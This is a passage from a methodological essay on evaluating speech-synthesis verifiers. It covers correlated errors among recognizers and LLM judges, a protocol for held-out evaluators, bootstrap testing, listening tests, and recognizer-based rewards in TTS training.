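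Yu and Kang write that they fixed the pair in advance, as the largest public verifier in each family. This is good practice because it prevents them from choosing whichever pair happened to score best. But they used a larger wav2vec 2.0 model as an evaluator, so w2v2-base is not the largest public one.

### Why relatives add little

Averaging helps when mistakes differ, because one verifier's undue harshness on a recording can offset another's undue leniency. When two verifiers are too harsh on the same recording, their average is too harsh as well. Suppose k verifiers each have noise with variance σ², and the noise of any two has a correlation of ρ. Then:

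Variance of the averaged noise = σ² · (1 + (k − 1) · ρ) / k

Using three verifiers reduces the variance to a third of σ² if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1 the variance stays at σ² however many verifiers there are.

The earlier model of shared mistakes shows how this affects a reported score. In that model, verifier A was noisy and shared many mistakes with the evaluator, while verifier B was more accurate and shared none. The table adds two combinations, which average the verifiers' scores instead of their ranks. It assumes that A's noise is unrelated to B's. The relative of A is as noisy as A, shares as many mistakes with the evaluator, and has noise that correlates with A's at 0.6.

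| Verifier | True gain | Gain measured by the evaluator related to A |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| B alone | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| A and B | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| A and a relative of A | 0.57 | 1.08 |

A and B together choose the best speech, but the related evaluator scores them slightly below A alone. Adding a verifier from the evaluator's family barely improves the choice, yet it gets the highest score. The example uses invented numbers, so it proves nothing about F5-TTS, but it shows that a tie like the one at 1.61% could hide a real improvement. Combining A with B also leaves part of A's inflated credit in place, because averaging only halves the covariance with the evaluator.

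### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent nine language models from seven families are in practice, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

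The calculation has three steps:

1. For each judge, write 1 for every pair it got wrong and 0 for every pair it got right.
2. Correlate these lists for all 36 possible pairs of judges. The average correlation was 0.391.
3. Divide the number of judges by 1 + (k − 1) · ρ, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

This is the variance formula rearranged. The average of the nine judges is as noisy as the average of 2.18 independent ones. Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

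The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Comparing a panel with its best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge requires the correct answers. But the panel's confidence was also misleading, since the judges were wrong 9.1% of the time when all nine agreed.

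Not all of this correlation has to come from shared training, since some sentences are hard for everyone. To test how much difficulty explains, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among sentences on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.060, so difficulty measured this way explains little of the original correlation. However, human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard a sentence is for a language model, and the models may also use different definitions of the labels from the human annotators. In 26 of the 51 cases where the whole panel was wrong, the judges had mainly answered "contradiction" where people had not.

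Family was a poor guide to whether judges made independent errors. The errors of the two OpenAI judges correlated at 0.437 and those of the two Meta judges at 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for judges from different families. But the three highest correlations were all between families, the highest being 0.603 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average panel of seven. The most accurate judges tend to fail on the same hard sentences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same pattern on other tests.

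Avoiding verifiers built from one another probably matters more than choosing different brands. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Llama model for images and text and a related text-only model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, probably because developers built the first on the second. Distil-v3 and Whisper large-v3 are related in a similar way.

The benefit of combining the speech verifiers w2v2-base and distil-v3 depends on how correlated their mistakes are, which Yu and Kang don't report. If the correlation were as high as the average in Kohli's panel, the pair would be equivalent to 1.44 independent verifiers.

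### When one model checks another's reasoning

In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) combined language models in sequence. The first model answered a question that contained a misleading hint, such as a claim that most people had chosen a certain option. The second, the auditor, then read the first model's reasoning and gave the final answer. They used 200 questions for each of four kinds of hint: popular opinion, expert opinion, an irrelevant remark and the user's own view.

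The study concludes that an auditor from the same family is not enough. A GPT-4o auditor checking Qwen2.5-72B did better than a Qwen auditor on three of the four kinds of hint, but worse on the fourth, the user's own view, where it scored 64.0% against 72.5%. However, the Qwen auditor was checking a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the two auditors did not see the same reasoning. The full results, averaged here over the four kinds of hint, are also less clear-cut.

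| First model | Auditor | Auditor alone | First model and auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 77.6% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GLM-5 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MiniMax-M2.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% |

The same-family pair beat four of the five mixed pairs. GPT-4o gained 4.4 points over working alone and the Qwen auditor gained 3.1, but with so few questions the difference could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals and warn against reading much into gaps of a few points.

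The Kimi result is far too large to be due to chance. On questions with a hint about popular opinion, Qwen2.5-72B alone was right 83.0% of the time and Kimi alone 87.5%, but Kimi was right only 40.0% of the time after reading Qwen's reasoning. Two good models from different families can evidently make a very bad pair. Speech verifiers don't read each other's transcripts, so they can't mislead each other in this way, but the result is still a reason to test partners together rather than choose them only by family and individual strength.

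### Translations picked by several metrics

The best evidence for combining verifiers comes from machine translation, because people rated the translations. Kovacs and colleagues combined translation metrics by average rank and by worst rank, the two rules Yu and Kang later used for speech. One average-rank combination received the best human ratings overall and significantly beat greedy decoding (p < 0.001), which single metrics generally did not do.

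This is a stronger result than a lower WER from a third recognizer, since human raters share no training data or weights with the metrics. It fits the idea that a bad translation can win only if several metrics overrate it at once. The size of the benefit may not carry over to speech, where the candidates differ much less.

Combining metrics has worked less well for scoring translations than for picking them. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, MINTADJUST gave only a small improvement.

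### What a combination costs

For speech, most of the computing time goes to generating the candidates. F5-TTS needed 1.9 seconds to produce ten seconds of speech without selection, and about 3.8 seconds with three candidates and one verifier. The time was almost the same whether the verifier was w2v2-base or distil-v3, which is eight times as large, so a second verifier should add little time. Combining verifiers only starts to help at five candidates, and Yu and Kang give no times for five or ten.

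In translation, running the metrics can take more compute than any other step. With 128 candidates, MBR needs 16,256 comparisons per sentence, and each additional metric adds another 16,256.

Adding a weak verifier can also make the choice worse. In the model above, an equal-weight average of two verifiers with unrelated mistakes beats the better one only if the other's noise variance is less than three times the better one's. The worst-rank rule is especially vulnerable, because a poor verifier can rule out a good recording by ranking it last. In Kohli's panel, removing any one of six judges raised the accuracy of the majority vote, by up to 1.3 points.

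Weighting the judges by their accuracy barely helped in Kohli's study, raising the majority vote from 72.0% to 72.2%. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, found that keeping the full panel can be better than dropping the weak judges when the goal is a reliable probability and some correct answers are available for calibration. That finding gives little reason to keep a weak recognizer in best-of-N selection, where the verifier only has to pick a winner.

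The last drawback of combining verifiers is that it leaves fewer evaluators from other families. Once Distil-Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 both help to choose the recordings, two of Yu and Kang's three evaluators are related to the verifier. Only HuBERT is from another family, and adding a HuBERT model to the combination would leave none.

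## How should verifiers be compared so that no family is favoured?

A fair comparison needs an evaluator that shares no lineage with any of the verifiers. Each recognizer used as a verifier leaves fewer candidates for the evaluator, so it is best to choose the evaluator first. The eight steps below are for a test like Yu and Kang's, in which several verifiers choose from the recordings of one TTS system. Except for the listening test, the steps mostly require planning and record-keeping.

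### 1. List where every model comes from

The list should include each recognizer's initial weights, its teacher model if it had one, its training audio and the source of the transcripts. A family name leaves out most of this. For example, the names "HuBERT" and "wav2vec 2.0" don't show that the two evaluators were probably trained on the same LibriSpeech transcripts. If a developer has not published the training data, the entry should be "unknown", and the recognizer shouldn't count as independent.

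The generator belongs on the list too. In *SwanVoice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) transcribed the training audio for their TTS system with one recognizer, SenseVoice-Small, and measured the finished system's errors with another, FunASR-Nano. They cite the same report for both recognizers, so the two are probably related, and the system may have learned from transcripts that suit its evaluator. This matters most when comparing SwanVoice with other TTS systems, because verifiers that all choose from SwanVoice's own recordings would benefit about equally.

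### 2. Fix the recordings and cross every verifier with every evaluator

The TTS system generates all the candidates once, and every recognizer transcribes every candidate once. With 1,127 sentences and ten candidates per sentence, each recognizer produces 11,270 transcripts. Researchers can use the saved transcripts to work out any verifier's choices and any evaluator's scores, for any number of candidates up to ten. Saving the transcripts also avoids the small changes that gave Yu and Kang two different Whisper scores for the same unselected recordings.

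A complete set of transcripts also solves the problem of ties. If a verifier rates candidates 1 and 3 equally and the evaluator gives them 10% and 0%, the verifier can get the average, 5%, for that sentence. This is the expected score from choosing between the two at random, without the noise of a single choice. For the same reason, the average over all ten candidates is a steadier baseline for unselected speech than the score of the first one.

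*Who Judges Matters* is a good model for crossing judge families with candidate families. Its balanced design gave each of the 16 combinations exactly 582 results, so no judge can appear lenient just because it was given better answers. If a recognizer serves as both verifier and evaluator, its score for its own choices is an oracle result and should be labelled as one in the table.

### 3. Name the held-out evaluator before seeing any scores

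The evaluator that decides the comparison has to be unrelated to all the verifiers, and researchers have to commit to it in advance. If they choose it after seeing the results, they can usually find one that supports the verifier they prefer. For example, if two verifiers are equally good and three evaluators rank them independently at random, the chance that at least one evaluator puts the preferred verifier first is 7 in 8.

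The evaluator also has to be good at the task. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a test of synthetic speech in Pashto, uses a recognizer built for that language as its reference instead of a general multilingual one. The paper first checks this recognizer on separate test data and also reports its WER on natural Pashto speech. It lists results from every other recognizer under that recognizer's name.

Rules for dropping an evaluator also need to be set before the scores arrive. *Who Judges Matters* tried a fifth model, Falcon 40B, which called a tie in 88.5% of its judgments, compared with an average of 3.4% for the others. The study excluded Falcon under criteria set before calculating any family preference, and still reported the results with Falcon included as a check. For speech, such a rule could be a maximum WER on human recordings of the test sentences.

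Yu and Kang recommend reporting WER under at least two families "with disjoint training lineages". This is much better than relying on one evaluator, but it only requires the evaluators to be unrelated to each other, not to the verifiers. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 nearly meet the condition, yet each is related to one of the two main verifiers. Such a pair can expose a bias, as it did in Yu and Kang's experiment, but can't show which verifier is better.

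Averaging the two scores does not reliably remove the bias. If distil-v3's true lead is q, its leads under Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 are q + a and q − b, where a and b are the advantages each evaluator gives its own family. The average is q + (a − b)/2, which equals the true lead only if the two advantages are the same size. Better advice would be to use at least one evaluator unrelated to every verifier, and preferably two that are also unrelated to each other.

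For distil-v3 and w2v2-base, a recognizer from the Parakeet or Canary family might qualify. Someone would first have to check whether its training data includes LibriSpeech or transcripts generated by Whisper.

### 4. Apply one set of spelling rules to everything

All transcripts, including those typed by listeners, need the same normalization, both when the verifier chooses and when the evaluator scores. De Oliveira and colleagues used the same rules for people and recognizers, except where they stated otherwise.

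A comparison is safer if its rules were not developed around one of the recognizers. Borodin and colleagues applied Whisper's normalizer to all their transcripts, although Whisper was one of the three recognizers they used. They also accepted differences in spacing, such as "any thing" for "anything", and acknowledge revising their matching rule after looking at transcripts from the test. Settling such rules on separate sentences removes the worry that they favour one recognizer.

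A normalizer cannot restore wording that a recognizer has already rewritten. Luo and Wan used a protocol to limit how often their recognizers converted spoken numbers into standard written form. They warn that the protocol reduces such rewriting but cannot fully prevent it for units and names.

Researchers can check whether formatting affects the result by scoring the same transcripts under two or three sets of rules, for example with and without spaces. If a verifier's lead disappears when the rules change, the lead probably came from formatting. Researchers can also read the words on which the verifiers' scores differ, and there may be only about a hundred of these in a comparison as close as Yu and Kang's.

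### 5. Report the whole table

A mean over several evaluators depends on which evaluators it includes. Adding a second Whisper evaluator to Yu and Kang's three would probably improve distil-v3's average without any change in the speech. The full table has a row for each verifier and a column for each evaluator, with further rows for unselected speech, the oracle's choices and human recordings. Borodin and colleagues recommend breaking down the errors on human recordings by word frequency, because recognizers often miss rare words. They also recommend showing the single-candidate result next to any result that pools several candidates.

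WER is sensitive to a few terrible transcripts, so a second measure is useful. *PashtoTTS-Bench* also reports the share of sentences with no errors. By that measure, a transcript with a WER of 500% counts as one failed sentence, as does a transcript with a single wrong word.

Another remedy is to cap each sample's error at 100%. In *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a system misread particular Japanese characters, and reported each result with and without this cap. For the original system, the cap reduced the error from 10.77% to 6.97%, so over a third of the measured error was the excess above 100%. A capped score would help show whether a few transcripts caused the odd jump in w2v2-base's WER with five candidates.

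The same-family contrast, the difference of differences calculated earlier, also needs a 95% confidence interval. Using the rough standard error estimated there, the interval for Yu and Kang's results is about −0.03 to 0.33 points with three candidates, which includes zero, and about 0.12 to 0.48 points with ten.

The table would be easier to judge if it included the number of sentences for which the two verifiers kept different recordings, and the number of those pairs in which the evaluator gave the two recordings different scores.

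### 6. Test the verifiers against each other

Comparing each verifier with unselected speech does not show which verifier is better. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, describe a paired bootstrap for comparing two recognizers, and it works just as well for two verifiers, A and B:

1. For each sentence, record the number of words m and the evaluator's error counts e_A and e_B for the recordings that A and B kept.
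2. Draw sentences at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the sample is as large as the original test set. Some sentences appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the difference in WER for the sample: ΔW = Σ(e_B − e_A) / Σm.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

Each sample uses the same sentences for both verifiers, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. A permutation test between the two verifiers serves a similar purpose. For the same-family contrast, the program calculates the gap between the verifiers under each evaluator in each sample, then subtracts one gap from the other.

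This formula divides total errors by total words, while the F5-TTS scoring script averages the WERs of the sentences. Either can work, but they weight short sentences differently, so researchers need to choose one in advance.

### Sentences that are not independent

Sentences by the same speaker may share the same problems, and resampling them separately makes the confidence interval too narrow. Liu and Peng therefore group related sentences into blocks, such as all sentences by one speaker, and resample whole blocks.

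In a simulation with 3,000 sentences of 100 words each, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true difference only 41.2% of the time when errors were correlated at 0.4 within blocks of 30 sentences. The blockwise interval contained it 95.9% of the time. On two sets of real recordings, the blockwise standard errors were about 1.6 and 2.3 times as large as the ordinary ones.

Those recordings were conversations and meetings, so the correction may be smaller for separate audiobook sentences. But F5-TTS imitates a voice sample, and a poor sample could affect every sentence generated from it. Speakers are therefore the natural blocks. If the test repeats a sentence with new candidates, all versions of that sentence should also be in one block. Borodin and colleagues did this with sentences that appeared twice in FLEURS.

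### How many sentences are enough?

*Confidence Intervals for ASR-Based TTS Evaluation* (Taylor and Richmond, 2021) used a speech recognizer to re-score the English intelligibility tests of the Blizzard Challenge, a regular competition for speech synthesis. The recognizer's error rates were more reliable than those of online volunteers and of the mostly non-native speech experts, and it grouped the systems much as paid laboratory listeners did. The p-values began to stabilize at 400 to 800 test sentences.

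Yu and Kang's 1,127 sentences exceed that range, but the range comes from comparisons of different TTS systems, and two verifiers choosing from the same recordings differ far less. Reliable scores can still be biased, since a recognizer can consistently favor models from its own family.

A rough calculation shows how many sentences a close comparison needs. Suppose the evaluator gets 99 words right in one verifier's recordings and wrong in the other's. Verifier A wins 54 of these disputed words and B wins 45, so A leads by nine. If the verifiers were equally good and the words independent, each disputed word would be like a coin toss. The typical size of a chance lead would be the square root of 99, or about 10 words:

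z = (54 − 45) / √99 = 0.90

A result usually counts as significant when z reaches 1.96. With k times as many sentences, the expected lead grows by a factor of k but the chance variation by only √k, so z grows by √k. The required factor is:

k = (1.96 / 0.905)² = 4.7

A test of 1,127 sentences would have to grow to about 5,300. Even then, a real lead of this size would reach significance only about half the time, because the measured lead would often fall a little below the expected one. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 10,800 sentences, 9.6 times the original number.

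Yu and Kang don't report the number of disputed words, but the example is realistic. Their gap of 0.04 points under the wav2vec 2.0 evaluator was equivalent to about nine words, and the estimated standard error of 0.05 points to about 11. Correlated errors would raise the required number further. If grouping the sentences by speaker doubled the standard error, the test would need four times as many sentences, with new speakers as well as new texts.

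It also helps to name one main comparison. Three pairs of verifiers, three evaluators and three numbers of candidates allow 27 tests, and one or two of these would be expected to give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. *Who Judges Matters* guarded against searching for significant results by assigning 134 of its original 200 prompts to exploration and 66 to confirmation before the analysis.

### 7. Play the disputed recordings to listeners

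*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends that every paper on speech synthesis include a listening test unless there is a good reason not to, such as a well-established objective measure of the relevant quality. WER might be such a measure when systems differ widely, but not when the best-scoring system changes with the recognizer.

Playing every recording would waste most of the listeners' time. Where both verifiers kept the same recording, there is nothing to compare. The most useful sentences to play are those where the verifiers kept different recordings and the evaluator scored them differently. Listeners also need to hear a random sample of the pairs with equal scores, because recognizers can miss the same fault.

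Suppose that verifiers A and B kept different recordings for 480 of 1,127 sentences, and that the evaluator gave the two recordings different scores in 80 of these pairs and the same score in 400. Listeners hear all 80 pairs with different scores and a random sample of 80 from the other 400. In the 80 pairs with different scores, A's recordings have 12 fewer wrong words than B's. In the random sample, B's have one fewer, which scales up to five over all 400 pairs. A's estimated lead is therefore seven words, but without the random sample it would be 12. Each wrong word in the random sample counts five times, so the estimate needs an uncertainty interval that reflects this.

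The listeners must not know which verifier chose a recording. If wrong words are being counted, they should also type what they hear without seeing the text. De Oliveira and colleagues let their listeners pause and replay each recording and mark speech they couldn't understand. Each person should hear only one version of a sentence, since the first version could reveal the words in the second. Semantically unpredictable sentences, which *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* mentions for intelligibility tests, make words harder to guess from context, but they would require new recordings.

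A preference test is quicker, but it needs many pairs when the differences are rare. *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (2026) compared a learned selector with a rule based on UTMOS (an automatic naturalness score) for choosing the voice sample that a TTS system imitates. The study drew 72 cases at random from those where the two methods chose different samples, and shuffled the order and sides for each listener.

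The listeners' average preference for clarity was +0.02, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.23, so the test did not show a difference between the methods. In the study, Whisper scored the selector's output better in 20% of all such pairs, the rule's output better in 13%, and the two as equal in 67%. With so many ties, even listeners who always agreed with Whisper would have needed about 305 pairs for the interval to exclude zero, and real listeners would need more because they disagree with one another.

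Pairs that Whisper scores equally add almost nothing to that calculation. Playing listeners only the other pairs would reduce the number to about 100, which is the practical reason to concentrate on disputed recordings. In the 23 tested pairs where Whisper counted different numbers of word errors, 62% of the ratings that expressed a preference favored the output with fewer errors. With so few pairs, this is weak evidence that listeners and Whisper agree.

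The number of listeners also matters. In *Are we using enough listeners?*, Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter found that more than 60% of the 2014 Interspeech papers with listening tests of synthetic speech based their conclusions on fewer than 20 listeners. When they analysed naturalness ratings, the pattern of significant differences became stable only with more than 30 listeners. That threshold of 30 does not carry over directly to transcription, where each listener makes a decision about every word.

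### 8. Decide in advance what disagreement would mean

If researchers wait for the results, they can explain away whichever evaluator they dislike. A short table written beforehand prevents this:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The held-out evaluator and the listeners both favor A, and both intervals exclude zero | A is better for this TTS system and this kind of text |
| Each related evaluator favors its own relative, and the held-out evaluator's interval includes zero | There is no clear winner, and the family contrast is the main result |
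| The held-out evaluator favors A, but the listeners clearly favor B | B is better, and the evaluator is unsuitable for this comparison |
| The listeners' and the held-out evaluator's intervals both exclude any difference large enough to matter | The verifiers are equally good in practice, so the cheaper one is preferable |

The last row requires a threshold. Suppose only differences of at least 0.1 points matter. With three candidates, w2v2-base leads distil-v3 by 0.04 points under the wav2vec 2.0 evaluator, and the rough standard error gives an interval from −0.06 to 0.14. The interval includes both zero and values above 0.1, so the data establish neither a winner nor a practical tie.

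Yu and Kang's rule of using distil-v3 with ten candidates when the evaluator is known to be related to it would fail under this procedure. Distil-v3 is still a useful verifier, since its choices had a lower WER than unselected speech under all three evaluators. But the reduction was 16.5% under Whisper, 12.5% under HuBERT and only 5.3% under wav2vec 2.0. A developer who picked distil-v3 to match the evaluator and published only the Whisper figure would probably overstate the improvement in the speech.

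### A translation study that follows much of this advice

In their translation experiment, Tan and colleagues used CometKiwi-22 only to choose translations, then scored the choices with six other metrics. Two of those, COMET-22 and xCOMET, are related to CometKiwi. The neural metrics MetricX and Remedy and the overlap metrics BLEU and chrF++ are from outside the family.

The English-to-Chinese results for the largest model show why the outside metrics are useful:

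| Candidates | xCOMET | Remedy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.33 | 67.33 | 40.6 |
| 8 | 79.46 | 67.96 | 40.9 |
| 1,024 | 80.90 | 68.04 | 40.6 |

As the number of candidates grew from 8 to 1,024, xCOMET kept rising while Remedy barely moved and BLEU fell slightly. This could be a sign of family bias, but MetricX also kept improving, from −2.27 to −2.14 (closer to zero is better). The metrics may just differ in their sensitivity to small improvements. Someone who saw only xCOMET would be more confident in the extra candidates than the full table justifies.

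Four human raters each scored every passage of the English-to-Japanese translations, which was a much stronger check than another metric would have been. However, they did not rate the Icelandic translations, where the metrics disagreed most and human judgments would have been most useful. The study also used only one verifier, so it shows that picking translations with a metric can help, but not which metric picks best.

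### Recognizers as training rewards

The rule that a recognizer shouldn't score its own choices applies even more strongly to training. A verifier can only choose among existing recordings. In reinforcement learning, a TTS system generates speech, a reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring speech more likely. If the reward model is a recognizer, the system can learn over thousands of rounds to produce whatever that recognizer scores well, including speech that people wouldn't prefer.

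Slow speech is a known example. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* that TTS systems tend to slow down during such training because slower speech improves the recognizer's transcripts. They added a reward that discouraged unusual durations. The WER on English was 6.07% before training, 5.40% after training without this reward, and 5.28% with it.

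Adding a further reward for varied speech raised the WER to 5.58%, but Gao and colleagues report that people liked this version most in their subjective evaluation. They name the test set but not the recognizer used to measure the error rates, so readers can't tell whether it was related to the reward model.

Zhu and colleagues ran a more informative check. Many Japanese kanji characters have several pronunciations, and an ordinary transcript can look correct even if the system chose the wrong one. They therefore trained one system with a reward from Kana-Whisper, a Whisper-based recognizer that writes Japanese in a phonetic script, and another with a reward based on ordinary Whisper transcripts. They scored both systems with the reward recognizers and with an outside wav2vec 2.0 model.

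| System | Kanji error, Kana-Whisper | Kanji error, outside wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.77% | 16.69% |
| Fine-tuned on examples instead | 7.61% | 13.77% |
| Ordinary Whisper reward | 9.65% | 14.78% |
| Kana-Whisper reward | 7.17% | 11.52% |

When Kana-Whisper was the evaluator, training with its own reward led to 26% fewer errors than training with the ordinary reward. When an outside recognizer was the evaluator, the reduction was 22%, so most of the gain remained. The Kana-Whisper reward's lead over fine-tuning on examples was larger under the outside recognizer (16%) than under Kana-Whisper (6%), whereas simple favouritism would have made it smaller. However, Kana-Whisper and the fine-tuning examples came from the same earlier project, so Kana-Whisper may have favoured both systems.

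In the same experiment, training with the Kana-Whisper reward more than doubled the average output length within a few thousand steps when there was no penalty for moving too far from the original system. Adding the penalty largely prevented this.

Choosing when to stop training is another form of selection. Zhu and colleagues saved a version every 1,000 steps, kept the one with the best average score from the two reward recognizers on 20% of the test set, and reported results on the other 80%. Testing on new sentences guards against choosing a version that was lucky on particular texts, but only testing with a different recognizer can show whether it was chosen because it suited its evaluator. The wav2vec 2.0 model was not used in training or in this choice.

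Recent speech papers vary in how well they separate the roles:

| Study (2026) | Picked the recordings or gave the reward | Main evaluator | Check from outside the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asaria and colleagues | Whisper | Whisper | None |
| Borodin and colleagues | OWSM | OWSM | Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 |
| Yu and Kang | Distil-Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper | HuBERT, in part |
| Zhu and colleagues | Kana-Whisper or Whisper | The same two | wav2vec 2.0 |
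| Li and colleagues | A phone recognizer | FunASR-Nano | FunASR-Nano, if unrelated |

The phone recognizer that Li and colleagues used as a reward transcribes individual speech sounds instead of words. SwanVoice placed only ninth of 11 systems for word errors on single-speaker speech, and Li and colleagues call content accuracy its main limitation. Rewarding pronunciation evidently did not lead to a favourable score from FunASR-Nano.

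Their training also rewarded the system for sounding like the right speaker, but this reward was less separate from the evaluation. Its code came from Microsoft's UniSpeech project, and a model from the same line, UniSpeech-SAT, measured how consistent the voice was in the finished recordings. The reward compares the output with the voice sample, while the score compares parts of the output with one another. Even so, the models may be biased toward the same voices, just as related speech recognizers may make the same word errors.
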